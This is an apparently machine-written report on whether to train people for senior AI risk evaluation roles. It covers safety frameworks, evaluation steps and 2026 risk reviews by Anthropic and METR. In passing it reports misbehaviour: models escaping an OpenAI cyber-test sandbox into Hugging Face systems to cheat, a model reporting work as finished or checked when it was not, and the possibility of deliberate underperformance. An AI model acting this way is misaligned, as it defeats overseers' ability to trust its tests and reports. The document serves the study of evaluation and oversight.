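# Training People for Senior AI Risk Evaluation Roles as AI Automates Technical Work

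## What AI risk evaluators do and the case for training more of them

AI risk evaluation means finding out whether an AI system could contribute to severe harm and deciding what to do if it could. The field took shape around 2023, when companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models began to publish rules for handling dangerous ones. Evaluators work in those companies, nonprofits and governments. AI systems now do much of the engineering behind the tests, but people still decide what the results mean and whether a model is safe enough to build or release. Anyone planning a career or a grant in this area therefore needs to consider whether it makes sense to train more people to make those decisions.

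An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that bears on its risks. Much of the effort goes into dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Not every impressive skill qualifies. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. That depends on who is using the model. A state laboratory already has money, equipment and trained staff, and a novice has none of these, so the same answer from the same model may matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other. The primer accordingly asks evaluators to pin down six things:

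- the harmful outcome;
- the actor, and the resources that actor already has;
- the bottleneck the model removes;
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human and physical obstacles that remain;
- whether the same ability also helps defenders.

A score alone is rarely enough to judge an AI model's risk, so someone has to decide how much weight each finding deserves. CSIS cites two results that show why. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task.

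### What a safety framework asks for

A developer's response to such findings depends on its safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability or risk to required safeguards. The idea came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. The risks they most often address are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define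 and assess their thresholds.

Frameworks differ in how much they fix in advance. OpenAI has two levels, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines by their effect on the routes to severe harm. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes, and must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new ones, and needs safeguards during development as well. (The company was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

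Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also names thresholds, such as a system that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. But the company writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and sets out its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Under either approach, someone must eventually make a capability determination, the formal decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

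### Who evaluates

Developers test their own models first, since nobody else has full access to a model in training. How they organize this work internally changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its in-house preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. METR, one of the best known, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. In 2026 it reviewed two Anthropic risk reports, and one staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, is best known for testing whether models deceive the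 people who oversee them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which staff of both organisations contributed, notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information. Developers that share non-public information do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

Governments form the third group. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models in areas such as computer security, biology and chemistry, and helps fund METR. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, pays METR for technical advice on loss-of-control risks.

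The American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under voluntary agreements with major developers, it evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its role is unsettled. An executive order of June 2026 gave the classified testing of models' hacking ability to the Treasury and two security agencies, and Axios' *AI+ Government* found that the order gave the centre no role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center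 for AI safety* (2026) also describes a White House request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office.

### One evaluation, from threat model to release

Suppose a developer has a new model that may be very good at hacking. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the standard evaluation procedure to four steps: work out how the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. Adding the company's own decisions brings the total to about eight. Some of these steps call for judgment, and the rest are execution work, which means building, running and scoring tests to a given specification.

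1. Choose the threat model (judgment). Someone decides which harm to worry about, who would cause it and with what resources. A criminal gang with a chatbot raises different questions from a model that attacks systems on its own initiative. If the evaluators overlook a route to harm here, nothing later in the process is likely to catch it.

2. Set the threshold (judgment). A framework normally does this long before the particular model exists. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, quoted in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The definition puts no number on "many".

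3. Specify the proxy tasks (judgment). Nobody can let a model loose on a real power grid, so evaluators choose stand-ins, such as replicas of well-defended networks. A stand-in can reassure only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real attack. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this breaks down whenever the model has some other route to the same end, and that evaluators need considerable knowledge of the field to see such routes.

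4. Build the tests (execution). Engineers, or AI agents working for them, write the tasks, the scoring code and the sealed environment in which the model will run. The sealing matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

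5. Run the model (mostly execution). Evaluators try to draw out its full ability, a process they call elicitation. They give it tools and repeated attempts, and may use a version without the usual safety training. One decision inside this step is a matter of judgment: whether a failure shows that the model cannot do the task, or only that the testers did not try hard enough, or that the model underperformed on purpose.

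6. Score the results (execution). This covers success rates, comparisons with earlier models and with human experts, and a search of the logs for broken tasks and cheating.

7. Make the capability determination (judgment). The scores go to people who weigh them alongside expert opinion and decide which side of the threshold the model falls on. OpenAI's Astra went through this step twice: in August 2026 the company could not rule out the Critical level, and in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* it announced, after more tests, that the model had met it.

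8. Decide on safeguards and release (judgment). At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then rule on both the assessment and the plans for deployment. The board normally hears afterwards. It must give its own approval when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

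The last two steps are separate decisions, because a model can cross a threshold and still be acceptable to release with strong enough safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise lists "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its assessments, separate from the analysis of capabilities.

In practice, evaluators don't always follow these steps in order. Models improve until they score so high on a test that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. Evaluators call such a test saturated, and they then return to the third step. To get early warning, some evaluations also test for simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough for someone to notice and act.

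Evaluation engineering covers the fourth, fifth and sixth steps. A senior evaluation role is one whose holder decides, signs or formally advises on a risk conclusion, rather than producing test results. Holders include members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the lead author of an outside review, and the official who advises a minister on what a new model can do. Job titles are a poor guide to who holds these roles. METR lists its researchers as "Technical Staff", and in a small organisation the person who signs the review may also have written the test code.

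Some people in these roles are domain experts, trained in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or computer security. Others are machine-learning generalists, trained in building or studying AI models, who evaluate risks across several fields. Anthropic has written that it wants outside reviewers to have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, knowledge of how such evaluations can mislead, incentives to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. It adds that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this sort of review.

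### The case for investing, in six premises

As AI systems take over execution work, tests become cheaper and more plentiful, but people still have to interpret the results. Interpretation may be getting harder. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information will not fix this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. They want the supply of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. CSIS asks Congress to fund "durable government expertise". On this view, people who can judge risk well are becoming scarce relative to the need for them, and training should start now because it takes time.

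That conclusion follows only if six things are true.

1. Some judgment remains when execution is automated. The name for it is residual judgment: the decisions in an evaluation that are left for people once machines build, run and score the tests. If developers could write every such decision into a specification, there would be nothing to train for.

2. The judgment stays with humans. AI systems might learn to set threat models and weigh evidence as well as people do, and companies or governments might then let them. Institutions might also keep people in charge for reasons that have little to do with skill.

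3. There are enough senior roles. What counts here is openings for people who decide, sign or advise, which is a much narrower category than jobs in AI safety.

4. The roles have influence. The relevant measure is counterfactual influence, the difference a person makes to a decision compared with whoever would otherwise hold the role. A post can be powerful while the choice of occupant changes little.

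5. People can learn the skill in time. Good risk judgment might come mostly from talent, or from decades of feedback that this field cannot offer. And a ten-year apprenticeship is no help if the decisions that matter most fall within the next three.

6. The roles last long enough to beat the alternatives. Training uses up years and money that could go to technical safety research, to policy work or to the budgets of existing evaluators, so the jobs have to outlast the training by enough to make up for what those other uses would have achieved.

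If any one of the six premises is very weak, the case fails, even if the other five are strong. How strong each premise needs to be depends on who is judging the case.

The third premise can hold for an individual, who needs only one job, but fail for a funder. Suppose, for illustration, that ten senior posts open each year. A virologist who already advises a government on biosecurity may have a good chance at one of them, but ten posts are too few for a foundation that proposes to train two hundred people a year. The reverse can also happen. A one-in-ten chance of a senior role may be too slim for someone to leave a secure career, while a funder who backs fifty such people can expect about five to get there, which might justify the whole grant.

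Replaceability and the lifespan of the roles also affect the trainee and the funder differently. A trainee who takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled still has a salary and interesting work, but the funder's money has not changed any decision. If the roles disappear after four years, the trainee can use what they learned in another job, but the funder cannot recover its money. Unlike a single applicant, however, the funder can change the number of jobs by paying for posts as well as candidates, since evaluators such as METR depend on donations.

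## What judgment remains when testing is automated

A machine can take over a step in an evaluation once someone has written down what counts as doing it correctly. Examples include building a test to a specification, running it five hundred times and counting the successes. Residual judgment covers the remaining decisions, where two competent people with the same instructions and test results could reach different answers without either making an error that a check of the work would catch. AI systems may also learn to make these decisions, but they would have to do so without a specification to follow.

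Five kinds of decision fit this description:

1. Choosing the threat model. Which harms should evaluators look for?
2. Judging whether a test measures the real danger. Would a model that fails the test also fail at the real thing?
3. Weighing conflicting evidence. What follows when the experts are alarmed and the scores are low, or the reverse?
4. Inferring what nobody tested. How would the model do with better tools, on longer projects, or in a field the evaluators did not examine?
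5. Deciding how much risk is acceptable. If the danger is of a certain size, should the company build or release the model anyway?

Whether a test is valid, what conclusion mixed evidence supports, and what an untested model could do are questions of fact. A model either could help a team build a new weapon or could not, even if nobody ever finds out. How much risk to accept is a question of value, because it means weighing possible deaths against possible benefits, usually for people who had no say. Choosing a threat model involves both. The likelihood of each route to harm is a question of fact, but which harms deserve the most attention depends on what people care about. Values also affect the burden of proof, because evaluators who cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold have to decide which mistake they would rather make.

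Automation may affect factual judgments differently from judgments about how much risk to accept. Later events sometimes prove a factual judgment wrong, so people can score these judgments and use the scores to train or check an AI system. No later event can prove that a 2% chance of disaster was too much to accept. A company could still let an AI system decide how much risk to accept, but it would be handing over authority, and a good forecasting record would not settle whether it should.

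### Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was close to automating scientific research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that models doing most of the work in robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, and that models with dangerous goals of their own could cause worse harm. The company rated the risk "very low".

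Anthropic first narrowed the question to AI research, the field it knows best, and treated that as an early proxy for all other fields. It then compared Opus 4.6 with one of its own entry-level researchers, because a model that could not replace a junior employee could hardly replace a whole research staff.

The tests no longer clearly measured what Opus 4.6 could do. It solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard software problems, and it scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal set of machine-learning tasks. A second set imitated past projects by Anthropic's researchers. Its designer had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to a junior researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. That score means only that the test could not rule out equivalence, not that the model had reached it.

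Anthropic relied on a survey that asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and supporting software, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, even though they were using much the same model. The remaining evidence was a chart of capability over time, which suggested steady progress, but Anthropic said it had low confidence in that.

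The company considered all its risks together and concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business lets it do several useful things. No test score would have settled that decision about acceptable risk.

### What METR made of it

METR had access to nonpublic material, including the survey questions, and spent about seven weeks reviewing the automated-research section. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, sent to Anthropic on April 27, 2026, mostly lists problems with the survey.

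The most damaging problem was the choice of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, and even a unanimous result could not support "very low". The wording was also leading. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision on whether stricter safeguards were necessary, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because its controlled trials of AI and programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of this sort of self-report. It considered the small sample a minor problem.

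Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than no. Anthropic wrote to those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up messages, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

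METR also disputed the argument around the survey. It thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields but wanted to see an argument for that. It objected that full automation was the wrong threshold, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the original Risk Report had been its only evidence.

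| Decision | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Look for full automation of AI research, as a proxy for other fields | The proxy is probably sound but needs an argument; partial automation could be dangerous too |
| Validity of the test | Staff forecasts can stand in for saturated tests | Staff forecasts collected this way are little evidence |
| Conflicting evidence | The survey outweighs a pass on the second set of research tasks | Outside tests and public use outweigh a weak survey |
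| What nobody tested | A model that cannot replace a junior AI researcher cannot automate other fields | A model that could automate a field would probably have done so visibly by now |
| Acceptable risk | Development passes a cost-benefit test | Outside the scope of the review |

METR's review gives good reason to believe the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it gives no reason to trust the same method on the next model, for which the answer might be different. Some of METR's evidence did not exist in February, and a company deciding whether to release a model never has evidence from the months of public use that follow.

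### Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold

The next hard case came in June 2026, when Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with extra safeguards. A model crosses the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

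The strongest evidence on the other side came from a crop-defense exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect plants from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world leaders on the relevant crop disease or the fungus that causes it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That is uncomfortably close to what the threshold describes. Mythos 5 also predicted which modified viral shells would assemble correctly better than any earlier Claude model, and it stayed accurate when the testers supplied misleading training data.

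However, reviewers rarely saw the model produce an idea they considered new. It tended to accept the user's framing, and it carried out plans despite flaws it had already identified. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to draft catastrophic scenarios, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory before launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

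This case involved each kind of factual judgment. Someone had to decide whether performance at protecting rice is good evidence about the ability to attack people, how much to conclude from six teams when one unusually able generalist could skew the result, and how far to discount the good scores. Anthropic discounted them because, in its experience, AI systems do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and getting the best out of a model still takes considerable expertise. Both beliefs are reasonable, but the results don't determine how large the discount should be, and a smaller one might have reversed the verdict.

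Deciding how to act on the verdict also took judgment. Although Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as higher than for any earlier model and added filters to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research. For the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes, and treated Mythos 5 as having passed.

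Mythos 5 beat the best human results on all but one of the tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous ability to automate research, and the company stopped relying on them and turned to its own experience of working with the model. It had Claude search 886 everyday uses for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, and found 41 in which the model stated a guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. Mythos 5 was also roughly on trend on an index of capability, with no sign that progress was self-reinforcing. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

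Updates to an existing model line need less thought, because Anthropic can reason from a stronger model it has already assessed. It judged Claude Opus 4.8 this way, noting that it does not go beyond Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, makes the same comparison with Fable 5. Once someone has judged the strongest model, assessing weaker ones is nearly routine, so the demand for judgment depends much more on how often a developer releases a model stronger than its previous ones than on how many models it releases.

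### The August 2026 Risk Report

By August, Anthropic's strongest model was one it did not plan to release, known only as Model 2. The company admitted it was less confident than before about automated research, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low".

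The threshold would be met if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products, and that research was going significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Nobody can measure the speedup directly, because that requires estimating how quickly the same people would have worked in the same months without AI.

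Anthropic did introduce a new test, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, describes as a collection of real problems from inside the company that a model must trace to their root cause. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The test is a better instrument than a survey of 16 people, and its threshold was set in advance, but the results still need interpreting. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below Mythos Preview's 54.8%, although in June Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 slightly more capable. Either the test is noisy or it measures something narrower than research ability, and someone has to decide which before relying on the 85% threshold.

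The August estimates for novel biological weapons depend even less on testing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the chance that any given group tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. The totals Mowshowitz quotes are ten times higher, at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten groups.

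The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and most of the inputs are guesses about how governments and terrorists will behave. Mowshowitz thinks several of them are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release given the historical record. This is a dispute about facts, but Mowshowitz also objects that even 2% per decade would make this an extremely important risk. Two people could accept the same number and still disagree about whether to call it low, and Mowshowitz adds that "low" and "very low" seem to have no strict definition.

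One of the February ratings turned out to be wrong because of an untested assumption about the safeguards, which even a perfect capability test would have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop weapons requests did not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic then changed its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low", as Mowshowitz notes.

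### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

Decisions under OpenAI's framework depend on words that its staff have to interpret, although the framework's two fixed levels make it look more like a rule. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of the companies' reports on their 2025 models, gives an example from computer security. OpenAI justified a reassuring verdict partly by saying that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

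Google DeepMind's 2025 scores in the same field were low enough to make its reassuring conclusion plausible, but it published neither its thresholds nor what would have changed that conclusion. Its procedure treats acceptable risk as a separate decision, which makes the line between facts and values clearer. Even so, an outsider reading the results could not tell whether staff had applied a fixed rule or decided after seeing the scores.

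The companies also differ in how they handle uncertainty. OpenAI counted doubt against its Astra model, slowing the release when it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Anthropic also counted doubt against the model at its threshold for known biological weapons, but for novel ones it kept its "does not cross" finding and added safeguards anyway. These approaches reflect different judgments about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model's danger, and better data on the models would not show which judgment is right.

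### Would better tests remove the judgment?

A sceptic could argue that most of what is called judgment here only makes up for poor measurement. Anthropic asked 16 people for their opinion because its tests had stopped working. With a good test of research ability, it would not have needed anyone to judge whether staff forecasts are reliable. On this view, money for training people to interpret weak evidence would be better spent on producing stronger evidence.

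Much of this is right. METR's fixes for the survey are simple: add an answer for less than 1%, ask more people, and use neutral wording. Anthropic's June system card gives another example. The company found that a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one had been running on whatever type of processor was free. When it reran the test on a single type, some scores rose by more than 40%. This required only careful engineering, which AI systems can increasingly do.

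The usual reply is that models outgrow tests faster than evaluators can replace them, and Anthropic's record in 2026 supports this. In February, one set of research tasks was largely saturated and Opus 4.6 had just passed the threshold on another. By June, all but one of the tasks used to rule out capabilities could no longer do so, and METR's hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities either. On the root-cause test described in August, the best score was 22 points below the 85% mark. It had risen eight points between Mythos Preview, released in April, and Model 2, in use by mid-July. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, but at that pace models would reach the mark in less than a year.

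There is also reason to expect saturation to continue. A test that a company can run quickly before a release has to be short, self-contained and easy to score, and models master such tasks first. Anthropic wrote in February that Opus 4.6 might be nearing the level of junior researchers on well-scoped work with clear criteria for success, but staff said it couldn't run a vague project for a week. Testing that ability takes at least as long as the project, and then someone has to judge whether the result was any good.

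The reply has a weakness, though, because building tests is itself execution work. If AI systems make it much easier, evaluators may start replacing tests as fast as models saturate them. There would then be less need for some of the judgment that fills the gap today, so it seems unwise to plan a twenty-year career around that gap.

Better tests would help much less with the other decisions. Someone would still have to choose which harms to look for. Nobody can run the real experiment for the worst harms, so someone must always argue for what a substitute test implies about the real harm. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast of the danger, someone would have to decide whether to accept it.

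When it is hard to tell whether a model has a dangerous capability, developers can also assume that it does. Anthropic promised to write a full report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether each had crossed the relevant threshold. Developers then have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that might be dangerous.

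Finally, some judgment remains because companies choose to keep it. A company can set a sharp threshold in advance and promise to obey it, so that the later decision only requires reading a score. But according to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mowshowitz would rather see companies honour their thresholds even when a particular case seems not to count, since that is the purpose of committing in advance, but expects them to reinterpret the rules in both directions. If regulators or companies went back to fixed limits, people would have fewer decisions to make after each test, and more of the judgment would go into setting the limits.

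## Whether AI is learning to make these judgments

AI systems already do most of the execution work in an evaluation. If they also learn to make the five decisions described above as well as people do, training people for those decisions will be useful only until then. Several groups tried in 2026 to measure how close AI systems are to that point, and their results seem to conflict. The best AI systems now beat experts at choosing experiments, yet nearly all of them do no better than chance at picking the stronger of two AI safety research proposals. None of the studies tested an actual risk decision, so their relevance depends on how closely each task resembles an evaluator's work.

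### Choosing experiments

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* tests whether a model can choose good experiments, separately from whether it can write code, by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test reads an AI research problem, describes an experiment in words and interprets the outcome. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The two agents repeat this until they have used 40 hours on a single high-end processor or 120 hours have passed.

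Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to attempt the same eight tasks under the same limits. The experts could not use AI to help design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. A model's multiplier is the computing time the best expert used divided by the computing time the model needs to match that expert's result, so a model that needs ten hours to match what the expert achieved in twenty has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

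The human baseline is strong and the result is hard to dismiss, but it has limits that matter for risk evaluation. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models also still have trouble judging whether a result is meaningful. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Evaluators need to make such checks when they weigh conflicting evidence.

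The tasks also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt the tasks with the rule hidden, so they might have done worse too. The study did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

A side experiment comes closer to measuring whether models can infer what nobody tested. Models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. Their accuracy is about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the limit set by random noise. Progress here is slower, and on the current trend models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

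Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of a similar skill on real work. The company picked out 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, all moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it chose Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

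Those percentages overstate how often the models would improve on a researcher's judgment, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in practice, the model would have the better idea a little over 40% of the time. The second set is also some evidence that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude's way of writing, since it would have done so there too. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because the later model faced the same 129 cases, though chance could still account for several points of the rise.

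These results suggest that, in AI research, models overtook people at judgment about experiments roughly a year after they did at execution, though the gap may have been only a few months. Anthropic gives each new model some training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible, a task that is almost entirely execution. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026, so models overtook people during those eleven months. On TasteVal, which tests judgment, Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly behind the best experts, at 0.84, and Opus 5.5 was ahead of them by October. The two tests are not matched, so the estimate is rough.

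### When experts supply the right answer

AI systems do much worse on tests that use expert opinion as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

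Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, sampling error alone means Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the gap between it and the researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Some of the failures look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also rewarded a proposal for answering the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

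People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time when judgments at every level of confidence were counted, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 23% of cases the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. The 77% figure therefore describes the clearest cases and is weak evidence that people judge the rest well.

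*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory work in drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents the records available at the time and asked for the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to see that it mattered, which would be a serious failing in an evaluator. The 41% probably understates what agents can do in ordinary laboratory work, because the designers reworked any task that a model passed trivially, and a laboratory's decision is not always the best one.

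Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same sort in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals and compared them with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Here too, a model with a better idea than anyone in the field would have scored badly.

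### Designing an evaluation

The most directly relevant result comes from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included tasks that depend heavily on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

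Designing an evaluation means deciding what danger to look for and what would count as evidence of it, so this task covers both the choice of threat model and the validity of the test. METR's staff judged the designs, so the result depends on their idea of a useful evaluation. But they would also have used the designs, and a model that could replace them would presumably have produced at least one they wanted.

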